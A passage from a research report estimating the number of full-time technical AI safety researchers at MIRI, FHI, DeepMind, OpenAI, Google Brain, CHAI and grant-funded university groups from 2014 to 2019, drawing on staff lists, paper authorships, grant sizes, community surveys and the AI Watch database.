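| MIRI, 2014 | 3 | 3 | MIRI, 2014 review: 1 + 2 |
| MIRI, 2015 | 6 | 7 | Bourgon: 3 + 4 − 1; high figure adds one intern |
| MIRI, 2016 | 7 | 8 | MIRI, 2016 review: 6 + 1; high figure adds the same intern |
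| MIRI, 2017 | 9 | 11 | Low: MIRI, 2017 review, 7 + 5 − 3 (departures inferred). High: MIRI, 2019 appeal, 20 − 9 |
| MIRI, 2018 | 11 | 14 | MIRI, 2018 appeal: 9 + 2 to 11 + 2; high figure adds Kmett |
| MIRI, 2019 | 17 | 19 | MIRI, 2019 appeal: 9 + 8 to 11 + 8 |
| FHI, 2014 | gap | gap | Some technical work, no staff count |
| FHI, 2015 | gap | gap | About 18 people of all kinds, by calculation |
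| FHI, 2016 | 2 | 3 | FHI, annual review: Armstrong and Evans; high figure adds Drexler |
| FHI, 2017 | gap | gap | No technical headcount |
| FHI, 2018 | gap | gap | No technical headcount |
| FHI, 2019 | gap | gap | No technical headcount |

Adding FHI's two or three researchers raises the minimum derived from Farquhar's figures for the end of 2016 from 12–14 people to 14–17. Using the same number for the years marked as gaps would be a guess, though a safer one before 2016, when FHI was smaller and did little technical work, than in 2019, three years after the last usable list.

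## Safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain

Jan Leike left FHI in 2016 to join DeepMind's AI safety group. Pedro Ortega and Viktoriya Krakovna, a former Google engineer who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, joined at about the same time. Business Insider reported all three hires but couldn't establish when the group had formed.

MIRI published annual reviews, but DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain rarely listed their safety staff. The remaining evidence about their teams comes from hiring news, interviews and the names on research papers.

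### From six authors to one employee

One way to estimate a team's size is to collect the names on its papers and sort them by employer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a good test of this method because Dario Amodei, one of its co-authors, later said where they all worked. Amodei left Google for OpenAI in about July 2016, shortly after the paper came out. Wiblin (2017) interviewed him about a year later in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*.

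| Author | Employer in mid-2016 | Situation on 31 December 2016 | Full-time safety at a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | OpenAI, mainly safety | Yes |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain | Google Brain, interpretability | Borderline |
| Dan Mané | Google Brain | No sign that safety was his main job | No |
| John Schulman | OpenAI | OpenAI, not on the safety team Amodei described | No |
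| Paul Christiano | University of California, Berkeley | Doctoral student | Probably not yet |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford University | Stanford University | No |

The author list has six names, four of them at companies, but by the end of the year only Amodei was clearly a company employee whose main job was safety. Christiano soon joined him at OpenAI, after finishing a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, according to AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research. He may already have been working there part-time, which would be consistent with the 0.5 to 1.5 FTEs that *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* gives for OpenAI and Google Brain at the end of 2016.

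A second paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, came out in June 2017, with three authors from OpenAI and three from DeepMind. It describes a program that learns a task from people's judgments instead of a fixed score. The program shows someone two video clips of its own behaviour, and the person picks the better one. It uses many such choices to build a model of what the person wants, then learns to do well according to that model. Daniel Ziegler, an OpenAI engineer, said in an interview (Wiblin and Harris 2018, *PhD or programming?*) that a few hundred comparisons had taught a simulated hopping leg to do a backflip.

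The OpenAI authors were Amodei, Christiano and Tom Brown, but Amodei told Wiblin the following month that the safety team consisted of himself and Christiano. The DeepMind authors were Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* reports that Legg, a co-founder and the chief scientist of DeepMind, spent much of his time on hiring and on the company's direction, so he doesn't count as a full-time safety researcher.

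DeepMind had just hired three safety researchers, and three people from DeepMind co-wrote this paper, but only Leike was in both groups. Counting the names on a paper can therefore give the correct number of safety researchers even when most of those named are not the people being counted.

Lists of later papers also overcount because many authors worked elsewhere. ML Anthology's index of Shane Legg's publications, *Legg, Shane*, includes four safety-related papers from 2020, on subjects such as how a program can avoid side effects and learn what people want. The papers have 21 author credits, shared among 15 people. Legg is on all four. Stuart Armstrong was at FHI, and Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine were at Berkeley. Excluding Legg and these four leaves ten people who could have been on DeepMind's safety staff.

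Ten could also be too low. A paper takes months to write, so someone hired in November won't have appeared on one by the end of December. A researcher whose experiments failed may also have worked on safety all year without publishing a paper.

### OpenAI, 2017 to 2019

OpenAI had about 55 staff in July 2017. Amodei said that a third person would join the safety team in a few weeks, but later in the same interview he put the number doing technical safety work at "three or four people now". He may have been counting the new recruit already, or colleagues such as Brown who did some safety work without belonging to the team. Amodei himself divided his time between safety, transfer learning (applying what a program has learned in one setting to another) and a little strategy.

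By November 2018 the team was running several small projects, each with one or two researchers. Ziegler, who had joined about four months earlier, turned the researchers' ideas into working prototypes, so he counts even though he was an engineer who had dropped out of his doctorate. Chris Olah and his collaborator Ludwig Schubert joined OpenAI around this time to work on interpretability. Including Christiano and Ziegler, that makes four identifiable people, or six if Amodei and the 2017 recruit were both still working mainly on safety.

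The best description of the teams at the end of 2019 is a May 2020 interview, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Hernandez, an OpenAI researcher, described four safety teams. Reflection, which Christiano led, studied how systems can learn from human feedback. Clarity tried to make the workings of AI systems visible, and had just released images showing what individual parts of several well-known models respond to. A third team worked on safe exploration, such as how a cleaning robot can learn its way around a house without breaking a vase.

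Hernandez's own team, Foresight, is harder to classify. It measured how quickly AI was advancing and why. One of its papers introduced a measurement that predicts how many computers can usefully train a system at once, and another showed that language models improve smoothly and predictably as they grow. Hernandez argued that better predictions make AI both safer and more capable. Even if that is true, measuring progress is closer to forecasting than to making a system safe, so this report counts Foresight as strategy research. OpenAI called it a safety team, so a count based on the company's label would include its members.

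He gave no total for any team. If each of the other three teams had at least two members, OpenAI had at least six technical safety researchers. Adding the Foresight team, which had three physicists and Hernandez, a former data scientist, would bring the figure to at least ten. Both figures depend on the teams not having changed much since December.

### DeepMind after the first hires

There is no comparable count for DeepMind in 2017 or 2018. Krakovna, Leike and Ortega were still writing papers with Legg in 2020, so they were very probably at DeepMind throughout. Martic was an author in 2017 and 2020. Laurent Orseau, who worked with Armstrong on interruptible systems in 2016, co-wrote two of the 2020 papers. That gives three people whom DeepMind hired for its safety group, or five with Martic and Orseau, whose main jobs are less certain.

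In December 2019, Leike described a larger operation in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). He said the "technical AGI safety team" had roughly three subteams. One studied what incentives a system would have in different situations, and another examined how DeepMind's best systems made their decisions. Leike led the third, which extended the human-feedback method to harder tasks. The idea was that people could train other AI systems to check parts of work too complicated for them to judge, such as the design of a computer chip.

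He didn't say how many people worked on any of this. Two people in each subteam would make six, and the ten possible staff members on the 2020 papers suggest the true number was higher.

Other DeepMind researchers, outside Leike's team, worked on verification, interpretability and resistance to deliberately misleading inputs. Some of them may well have been thinking about catastrophic risks. The figures here exclude these researchers because there is no statement of motive from them or their teams. Their exclusion is probably the largest source of error in the DeepMind figures.

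### Google Brain's borderline cases

Google Brain had no documented team devoted to AI safety, so its total depends almost entirely on whether interpretability and robustness research counts as safety work. Olah, for example, helped create DeepDream, a set of images that reveal what a neural network has learned to look for. 80,000 Hours describes it as part of a long effort to work out what goes on inside these systems. Olah also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so it is reasonable to think that safety was one of his motives, but it is much less clear whether it was the main purpose of his job at Google.

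OpenAI's Clarity team did interpretability research, and the company counted it among its safety teams. Olah could therefore have been counted as a borderline case before he joined OpenAI and as a full-time safety researcher afterward, even if he kept studying the same subject.

Catherine Olsson moved from OpenAI, where she had been a software engineer, to Google Brain, where by November 2018 she was on Ian Goodfellow's team. The team studied adversarial examples, such as pictures with changes that are too small for a person to notice but make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Olsson told Wiblin and Harris that nobody was likely to attack a real system by altering every pixel slightly, but she saw this as a toy problem that researchers needed to solve before such systems became powerful.

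That is enough to count her by motive, but she wasn't speaking for Goodfellow or the rest of the team. She was also sceptical of the category, and described AI safety as "a community of people who like to use the phrase". 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), a guide by a Google Brain engineer, likewise told job seekers that teams which didn't think of themselves as doing AI safety were working on related problems, which makes a headcount nearly impossible. A figure of zero or one for Google Brain counts only people who can be named, and the true number could be several higher.

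OpenAI had a milder version of the same problem. When Amodei and Christiano published the human-preferences paper, some of their colleagues recognised it as safety research, while others thought it was ordinary machine learning and couldn't see the connection to more advanced AI.

### Researchers who changed employers

Part of the companies' growth came from people who had already been working on AI safety somewhere else. The documented moves are these:

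| Researcher | From | To | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | FHI | DeepMind | 2016 |
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | OpenAI | About July 2016 |
| Paul Christiano | University of California, Berkeley | OpenAI | By July 2017 |
| Catherine Olsson | OpenAI | Google Brain | By November 2018 |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain | OpenAI | Late 2018 |

Leike, one of the three people DeepMind hired in 2016, was already in the field, so those hires added at most two researchers to it. Amodei's move from Google gave OpenAI a safety researcher, but it added one to the field only if he had mainly worked on something other than safety at Google.

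*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* doesn't name the researchers who left MIRI and FHI for the companies, and none of the moves in the table is from MIRI. It's unlikely that any of MIRI's full-time researchers went to a company in 2016, since by its figures it began the year with six, hired one and ended with seven. The researchers who left MIRI may have been associates or visitors, who weren't included in its total. If so, their moves added to the number of full-time researchers.

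Such moves affected spending far more than headcount. Farquhar estimated that a researcher who left a poorly funded job at a non-profit for OpenAI would cost about ten times as much afterwards. Spending on AI safety could therefore rise steeply in a year even if the same people were doing the work.

The employers also competed for newcomers. Ziegler had offers from both MIRI and OpenAI, and accepting either would have added one person to the field.

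Christiano, like Leike, appeared on more than one organisation's list at once. In September 2019 he was on OpenAI's safety team, but *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) also lists him as a research associate at FHI and a board member of Ought, a research non-profit. Adding up the people named on the three organisations' web pages could have counted him three times. This report counts each person once, at their main paid job.

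Departures are harder to date than arrivals. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, Christiano mentioned that Geoffrey Irving's departure had left him managing OpenAI's alignment team, but did not say when Irving left. If that team was Reflection, Irving left before May 2020, and may or may not still have been at OpenAI on 31 December 2019. Later biographies can also mislead. Leike became OpenAI's head of alignment in 2021, but he belongs in DeepMind's total from the end of 2016 to the end of 2019.

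### Company figures by year

The low figures count people with a documented safety job, or two people per team where only the teams are known. The high figures add the borderline cases. A plus sign means there were probably more people whom the sources don't identify.

| Company and year | Low | High | Source and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2015 | 0 | 1 | *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*: one researcher before the 2016 hires, start date unknown |
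| OpenAI, 2015 | 0 | 0 | Wiblin: both members of the 2017 team arrived later |
| Google Brain, 2015 | gap | gap | Some industry involvement, no headcount |
| DeepMind, 2016 | 3 | 4 | Business Insider: three hires; high figure adds the earlier researcher |
| OpenAI, 2016 | 1 | 2 | Wiblin: Amodei; high figure adds a possible part-timer |
| Google Brain, 2016 | 0 | 1 | High figure adds Olah |
| DeepMind, 2017 | 3 | 5+ | Same three hires; high figure adds Martic and Orseau |
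| OpenAI, 2017 | 3 | 4+ | Wiblin: July figures, including the new recruit |
| Google Brain, 2017 | 0 | 1+ | High figure adds Olah |
| DeepMind, 2018 | 3 | 5+ | Same people as in 2017 |
| OpenAI, 2018 | 4 | 6+ | Christiano, Ziegler, Olah and Schubert; high figure adds Amodei and the 2017 recruit |
| Google Brain, 2018 | 0 | 1+ | Wiblin and Harris: high figure adds Olsson |
| DeepMind, 2019 | 6 | 10+ | Future of Life Institute: three subteams; high figure from 2020 papers |
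| OpenAI, 2019 | 6 | 10+ | Koehler and colleagues: three teams in May 2020; high figure adds Foresight |
| Google Brain, 2019 | gap | gap | No usable evidence |

The low figure for DeepMind in 2016 is three, on the assumption that the earlier researcher spent most of their time on something else. Using that figure would lower the minimum for MIRI and the three companies that year from 12 to 11.

The three companies' totals for 2018 add up to between 7 and 12 researchers, which looks too low beside Mindermann's list of 37 full-time researchers outside MIRI that September. CHAI's Berkeley branch accounted for perhaps 8 to 11 of the 37, and FHI for two or three if its technical staff hadn't changed since 2016. That leaves 23 to 27 people at the three companies, at other universities and in smaller groups. If at least half of them worked at the companies, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain had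 more safety researchers than anyone can now name from interviews and papers.

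## University groups and grant holders

Subtracting CHAI, FHI and the known company staff from Mindermann's figure of 37 full-time researchers leaves 11 to 20 people. Some of them were probably at the companies, and others worked at universities, where "full-time" is hardest to define. A doctoral student, for example, may start working on AI safety halfway through a degree.

### Professors, students and interns at CHAI

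When CHAI opened in August 2016, the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, gave it $5.6 million, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Besides Berkeley, the centre has branches at Cornell and the University of Michigan.

CHAI's early papers had more professors on them than students. Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, treats *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (2016) as one of the foundations of CHAI's work. It describes a game in which a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows, so the robot has to work it out from the person's behaviour. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student, wrote it with the three professors who supervised him. The same four people wrote *The off-switch game* (2017), about a robot that lets people switch it off because it believes they know best. Of the four, only Hadfield-Menell could have been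 working on safety full-time, and it isn't clear when he began. CHAI's *Spotlights* mentions that his research turned towards AI safety at Berkeley but gives no date.

Rohin Shah is easier to classify, because he switched from programming language theory to AI safety during his doctorate and joined CHAI in autumn 2017. Jaime Fisac, who finished his doctorate in 2019, is a borderline case. Russell counts 12 of Fisac's 21 papers since July 2016 as directly related to CHAI's goals, and describes most of the others as about "more classical notions of safe AI systems", such as self-driving cars that stay within set limits.

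Andrew Critch could easily be counted twice. He took leave from MIRI to help launch CHAI and became CHAI's first research scientist in March 2018. MIRI's total for the end of 2017 may still include him, so this report counts him at CHAI only from 2018.

At the end of 2018, CHAI reported that four of its graduate students (Shah, Hadfield-Menell, Adam Gleave and Daniel Filan) had attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Two interns, Matthew Rahtz and Aaron Tucker, also went. Five researchers, Critch and the four students, have a clear claim to be on the list.

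Filan was the CHAI member who, in the thread about Mindermann's list, put the Berkeley branch at the equivalent of 8 to 11 researchers. The number depends on the month because of interns, one of the difficulties he mentioned. In August 2018, CHAI and MIRI had enough research interns between them to hold a weekend workshop, but most summer interns would have left by 31 December. His estimate may also include fractions of professors. But Filan worked there, so 8 is probably closer to the truth for 2018 than the five people named above.

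The best breakdown of CHAI's members dates from September 2020, nine months after the period covered here. CHAI then had 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and 5 other staff, or about 62 people, plus "many" undergraduates and interns. Roughly 25 of the 30 researchers were doctoral students, including six who had just arrived, a record intake. Without those six, CHAI would have had about 24 graduate and postdoctoral researchers at the end of 2019. If the 2020 total already excluded Shah and Hadfield-Menell, who were both about to finish, the figure would be about 26.

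This figure is an upper limit. It covers all three universities, whereas Filan's estimate covers only Berkeley, and it includes students whose main subject may have been robotics or game theory. It also depends on nobody else having joined or left in 2020. Attendance at CHAI's annual workshop, which rose from 30 people in 2017 to 90 in 2019, is an even worse guide to CHAI's size because CHAI invited professors, researchers from elsewhere and some newcomers each year.

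### The 37 awards of 2015

The other large source of university research time was the Future of Life Institute's first grant round. Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won awards, according to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The "$11M" in the title covers the whole programme. The institute has given the total for the first round as $6.5 million, about $7 million and $7.1 million, while the awards listed in its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) add up to $6.7 million.

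Much of that money had nothing to do with technical work. Sorting the awards by their titles and project summaries gives this division:

| Kind of award | Awards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Technical projects | 21 | $3.41 million |
| Borderline projects | 4 | $0.62 million |
| Policy, ethics, economics and forecasting projects | 7 | $0.72 million |
| Strategy research centre at Oxford | 1 | $1.50 million |
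| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45 million |

The technical projects include Percy Liang's at Stanford, on detecting when an AI system is about to fail, and Owain Evans's at Oxford, on inferring what people value from their imperfect choices. Heather Roff's study of human control over autonomous weapons is policy research. Michael Wellman's project at Michigan, on the threat that AI poses to the financial system, is one of the borderline projects. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to the round and reviewed it in 2017. It counted six policy and strategy projects without naming them, so it must have classified the projects slightly differently from this report.

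Even 21 may be too high under the rule on motive. The call for proposals gave priority to research that would keep AI safe if its abilities grew far beyond current levels, but it also accepted work on near-term problems that looked like a first step. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had grown more worried that some applicants would call their existing research AI safety and carry on with it. It thought 13 of the 37 projects were either especially likely to help the field grow or promising enough that it might have funded them itself. However, it had not evaluated them in depth, and it was judging the projects' usefulness, not the researchers' motives.

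### From an award to a researcher

Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University received $200,000 to study how AI systems can recognise unfamiliar situations and then act cautiously or ask a person for help. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* allowed projects of up to three years. If Dietterich's project ran for all three, the grant averaged about $66,700 a year.

What that would buy depends on the cost of a researcher. Open Philanthropy remarked that $60,000 a year was less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. Taking $60,000 as the lowest plausible cost and $100,000 as a high one gives:

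$66,700 / $60,000 ≈ 1.1 FTE

$66,700 / $100,000 ≈ 0.7 FTE

The true figure was probably lower, because the rules also let grant holders spend money on travel, equipment and their own summer salaries. The grant therefore paid for about one student. But when Dietterich gave a talk on anomaly detection (spotting unusual data) at a conference in June 2016, the Future of Life Institute listed seven people's names with the talk in its record of grant holders' activities. Counting all seven as full-time safety researchers would overstate the time the grant paid for at least sixfold.

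Katja Grace wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) that $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute and $8,700 from FHI would together pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website. Her project was forecasting, so it doesn't count here, but a grant of around $50,000 evidently bought less than a year of one person's time.

The same method works for the whole round, excluding four people who belong in other totals: Benja Fallenstein (MIRI), Evans (FHI), and Russell and Paul Christiano (both at Berkeley). Without their awards, 17 technical projects remain, worth $2.54 million.

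The timing is less certain. The Future of Life Institute spent $2.9 million in 2015, and 89% of it went on research grants, mostly as first instalments. But money takes months to pass through a university's administration. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* therefore assumes that grant holders spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their awards in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later. Applied to the 17 projects, that schedule gives:

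| Year | Spending | FTE at $100,000 each | FTE at $60,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | $939,000 | 9.4 | 15.6 |
| 2017 | $786,000 | 7.9 | 13.1 |
| 2018 or later | $812,000 | 8.1 | 13.5 |

Including the four borderline projects would add two to four FTE in 2016. The awards could run for three years from September 2015, so most should have ended by September 2018. The last row is therefore weak evidence of who was still working on 31 December. Farquhar warned at the time of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, though the institute had just announced a second round of grants. Some students will have continued with other funding, and some will have moved to other subjects.

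The institute also paid its multi-year awards as a series of one-year grants. Grant holders told Open Philanthropy that this made it harder to plan hiring and get university approval for it. A professor who waited for the second payment before taking on a student would have had nobody working in the first year.

### Why the grant holders themselves don't count

The institute's grants paid largely for students and assistants, many of whom are not named on the list of awards. The list names the principal investigators, professors who had other jobs. Counting them would be much simpler, and gives 21 technical researchers, or 25 with the borderline projects. That is not far above the 9 to 16 FTE calculated for 2016, but the similarity doesn't support the simpler method, because the two figures count mostly different people.

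Most of these professors belong with the people whom Mindermann listed as part-time, because they had other work. The Future of Life Institute lists 19 talks and panel discussions that Russell took part in between November 2015 and June 2016, from Davos to Seoul. In spring 2016 he also taught a graduate course on human-compatible AI with Anca Dragan. This work helped the field, and some of it probably brought in students, but it was not full-time research. Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when he won his grant, and was also lecturing on how AI could help manage ecosystems. Evans and Fallenstein are clear exceptions, since technical safety was their main job, but FHI's and MIRI's totals already include them.

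The institute lowered its average grant so that it could fund more projects, which concerned some applicants. It had planned project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, but 10 of the 32 it awarded were below $100,000. Splitting the same budget into smaller grants increased the number of principal investigators without funding any more research time.

Double counting is a risk here too. AI Watch, an online database of people and organisations in AI safety, lists Russell under seven organisations and Christiano under ten. An archived Wikipedia article, *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, lists Wellman and Bart Selman, who held grants at Michigan and Cornell, as CHAI faculty. Two more grant holders, Kaj Sotala and Ramana Kumar, were MIRI research associates. Later datasets give 2016 as the starting year for several professors' safety groups, which could lead to counting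 the professors as well as their students.

### Students elsewhere and independent researchers

A count is most likely to miss doctoral students outside CHAI. GiveWell noted in August 2015 that Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford and a scientific adviser to the Open Philanthropy Project. His award on the list was $88,050 to run a summer programme in rationality and cognition. A count of technical grants would therefore leave him out, and a count of all 37 awards would include him only because of the summer programme. He may have worked mainly on safety, but neither his award nor his advisory role shows whether he did, so he appears only in the high figures below.

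At Carnegie Mellon, Nathan Fulton presented work supported by André Platzer's $200,000 grant. The project was about proving that software-controlled machines, such as cars, will behave as intended. Fulton isn't named in the list of awards, though he evidently did some of the research. Like Kmett's work at MIRI, the project is a borderline case on motive.

Independent researchers had even less money. Sotala received $20,000 through Theiss Research, the smallest award in the round, to study how AI systems might learn human values by forming concepts as people do. That would pay one person for four months at $60,000 a year. Long Ouyang, also at Theiss Research, received $99,750 to make it easier for people to tell computers what they want, enough for about 20 months at the same rate. There is no sign of what either researcher did for the rest of the three years.

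Interns who left CHAI can also drop off the staff lists. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* reports that Alex Turner, a former intern, was one of two winners of a prize for AI alignment research, with a paper on limiting an AI system's impact. He was clearly still doing technical safety work, but he was no longer listed among CHAI's staff. Mindermann may have been more likely than most to notice such people, because he wrote a paper in 2018 with Shah, Gleave and Hadfield-Menell and so knew at least some of the Berkeley group personally.

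### University figures by year

The low figures include only named people whose main work was technical AI safety. The high figures add borderline cases and, for 2016 and 2017, the FTE that the 17 grants could have paid for at $60,000 per FTE. The high figures for those two years therefore combine a number of people with an amount of working time. A plus sign means there were probably others.

| Group and year | Low | High | Source and reasoning |
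|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, 2015 | 0 | 2 | High figure adds Hadfield-Menell and Christiano, both doctoral students |
| CHAI, 2016 | 1 | 2 | Hadfield-Menell; high figure adds Fisac. Christiano is left to OpenAI's high figure |
| CHAI, 2017 | 2 | 6 | Hadfield-Menell and Shah; high figure adds Fisac, Filan, Gleave and Smitha Milli, an author on two of the year's papers |
| CHAI, 2018 | 5 | 11 | Four students and Critch; high figure is Filan's |
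| CHAI, 2019 | 6 | 26 | The same five and Michael Dennis, who spoke for CHAI at a summer school that July; high figure from Russell, 30 − 6 + 2 |
| Elsewhere, 2015 | 0 | 1+ | GiveWell: high figure adds Steinhardt |
| Elsewhere, 2016 | 0 | 17 | Grants, 16 FTE; high figure also adds Steinhardt |
| Elsewhere, 2017 | 0 | 13+ | Grants, 13 FTE |
| Elsewhere, 2018 | 0 | 1+ | High figure adds Turner; most of the 2015 grants had probably ended |
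| Elsewhere, 2019 | gap | gap | No usable evidence |

The number of people outside CHAI appears to fall between 2017 and 2018 because the evidence changes: the grants stop, and only one name replaces them. The low estimate of zero for 2018 is almost certainly wrong. If even a quarter of the 11 to 20 unplaced people on Mindermann's list were at other universities or working independently, the number would be three to five.

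## Community surveys and the AI Watch database

Surveys and databases can include people who appear on no staff list, such as a doctoral student at a university without a safety group. The Effective Altruism Survey was a natural place to look for them because many people came to AI safety through that movement. Issa Rice began building AI Watch, a database of names collected from many places, in October 2017. Both sources give figures in the hundreds or thousands, far above the staff lists' totals, because neither was designed to count full-time technical researchers.

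### What people told the 2019 survey

Respondents to the 2019 survey could mark more than one problem area they were working on. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) reports that AI received 18% of the answers from the most engaged respondents, more than any other area. These results include no separate figure for technical AI research.

The 18% is a share of answers, which 80,000 Hours scaled so that the areas would add up to about 100%. Suppose 100 people mark two areas each and 36 of them mark AI. AI then gets 36 of the 200 answers, or 18%, although 36% of the people say they work on it. Such a share is closer to a full-time equivalent than to a headcount only if people divide their time evenly between the areas they mark.

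Turning the 18% into a number of people requires knowing how many highly engaged members the movement had. David Moss worked this out in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* from a five-point scale on which respondents rated their own involvement. Level 4 was chosen by 470 people, and 456 chose level 5, which meant heavy involvement, such as running a local group or working for an organisation aligned with the movement.

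Moss then compared the survey with groups whose size he roughly knew. In a chat channel shared by three of the movement's organisations, 11 of 28 people said they had taken the survey. The survey had 613 respondents who described themselves as members of the movement's online forum, which had about 1,522 active accounts, and 907 who belonged to local groups, which had about 2,124 regular attendees. All three comparisons suggest that around 40% of highly engaged people responded, which gives:

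Levels 4 and 5: 926 / 0.4 = 2,315 people, of whom 18% ≈ 417

Level 5 only: 456 / 0.4 = 1,140 people, of whom 18% ≈ 205

80,000 Hours published a slightly higher figure of 430 people working on AI, out of 2,357. It first described all 2,357 as level 5, then announced in October 2021 that its total of about 2,300 had included level 4. It also found that the level 4 answers were very similar to the level 5 answers, so 430 is still a fair estimate for the two levels together.

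### Why 430 is far too high for researchers

The scale measures involvement in a movement, and someone could reach level 4 by attending a conference or applying for careers advice. A student preparing for the field, a strategist at FHI and a technical researcher at MIRI could all have marked AI truthfully. At level 5, 202 of the 456 respondents worked for an organisation aligned with the movement. If the same proportion held among the 205 people at level 5 who marked AI, about 91 of them would be such employees, including strategists and managers. That is compatible with the 46 to 50 technical researchers estimated for September 2018 from Mindermann's list and MIRI's staff figures. The true number could be higher than 91, because a safety researcher at DeepMind may not have thought of DeepMind as an aligned organisation.

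A later estimate from 80,000 Hours also shows how broad the survey category was. In 2022 Benjamin Hilton estimated that about 300 people worldwide were working directly on the worst risks from AI, fewer than the survey implies for one movement three years earlier. He excluded people still building skills for the work. He also excluded himself, though he had just written 80,000 Hours' longest profile of the problem, and someone doing the same work in 2019 could reasonably have marked AI on the survey.

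Part-time work also inflates such figures. A commenter on the forum version of *How are resources in EA allocated across issues* pointed out that many people who marked community-building were volunteers, so the 885 people in the broader category that included it might amount to 450 full-time workers or fewer. The commenter thought this mostly affected that category. But another reader noted that people who mark an area may be generalists whose work only touches on it, and this could also apply to AI.

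The survey also missed people, because it could only find researchers who belonged to the movement and responded. One commenter guessed that fewer than 10% of the staff at some large animal welfare groups engaged with the movement's other concerns, and that far fewer filled in the survey. AI safety probably had closer ties to the movement, since Hilton thought that people from the movement had started most of the organisations devoted to AI safety. But a university researcher could hold a Future of Life Institute grant without any interest in effective altruism. These omissions make the survey less useful for finding the people missing from staff lists, but they are much smaller than its overcount.

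### The figure of 450 for 2021

McAleese's collection of earlier estimates includes one that the movement had about 2,000 highly engaged members in 2021, of whom 450 worked on AI safety. These figures most likely come from the table with 430 people out of 2,357, which 80,000 Hours published in August 2021 using answers from the 2019 survey. The 2020 survey didn't ask again what people were working on, so there was no newer result to use.

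The number 450 could also have come from a misreading, since it is close to 456, the number of respondents at level 5 who worked on anything at all. Whichever explanation is right, the figure isn't evidence about 2021, and putting it on a graph beside Todd's 30 for 2017 would suggest that the field had grown fifteenfold in four years.

### What a row in AI Watch records

Each row in AI Watch records one person's position at one organisation, with a job title and dates where Rice could find them. People who have held several positions, such as Russell and Christiano, have several rows. Even a single job can have two rows. Rice lists Dylan Hadfield-Menell under both CHAI and Berkeley, CHAI's host university. Beth Barnes and Elizabeth Barnes, both listed at CHAI, have separate entries but are probably the same person.

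Many of the people listed in AI Watch aren't researchers. On the site's *About* page, Rice says he has no firm criteria for inclusion and describes his rules as best guesses. He looks for original public work on AI safety, which can be a paper, a blog post or a substantial comment, and for names that come up often in discussions or on workshop lists. He also adds office managers at safety organisations. If an organisation is trying to build advanced AI and he can't tell which of its staff work on safety, he adds everyone. By June 2024 AI Watch listed 363 people under OpenAI, where the available evidence suggests that about six to ten people worked on safety at the end of 2019.

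According to the AI Watch code repository, the database also supplies data to Org Watch, a site that covers jobs outside AI safety. AI Watch's yearly totals may therefore include some rows unrelated to AI safety.

### Counting start dates

In the version updated on 16 June 2024, AI Watch had 9,061 positions. The number with a start date in a given year rose from 257 in 2014 to 872 in 2019, which looks like a record of the field's growth. To estimate how many people were in their posts at the end of each year, one might add up all the starts to date and subtract all the ends. This is what happens:

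| Year | Positions started | Positions ended | Apparently open on 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 257 | 63 | 1,101 |
| 2015 | 359 | 150 | 1,310 |
| 2016 | 627 | 218 | 1,719 |
| 2017 | 689 | 273 | 2,135 |
| 2018 | 841 | 388 | 2,588 |
| 2019 | 872 | 316 | 3,144 |

The method gives a total of 1,101 for the end of 2014, when MIRI had three technical researchers. Missing dates account for part of the overcount. Of the 9,061 positions, 1,109 have no start date and 6,172, or 68%, have no end date. A blank end date can mean that the person still holds the job or that Rice doesn't know when they left, so people who left years ago can stay in the total indefinitely.

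The type of work is missing even more often. Rice had not assigned a subject to 8,928 positions, or 98.5% of them. He had marked 49 as technical research, one as strategy and one as policy. The 49 are positions from any year that someone happened to label, so it is a coincidence that the number would be a believable headcount for 2018 or 2019. Rice warns beside both tables that so many values are unknown that the tables will only be useful in the future.

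The rise in start dates may also reflect when Rice collected them. He began in late 2017, and he says the people missing from the site are mostly individual researchers, interns and former staff of the main organisations. Someone who joined in 2014 and left in 2016 was therefore easier to miss than someone who joined in 2018 and was still on a team page. This would make growth look faster than it was, by an unknown amount.

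AI Watch is more useful as a list of names to check. One table lists 21 people across 11 research programmes, including Tom Everitt, who also appears under DeepMind, and Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought. Either could be among the people on Mindermann's list whom the staff records don't identify. The table's entry for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning lists nobody, although Hadfield-Menell and his supervisors had published their paper on it eight years earlier.

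### Three hundred people in 2022

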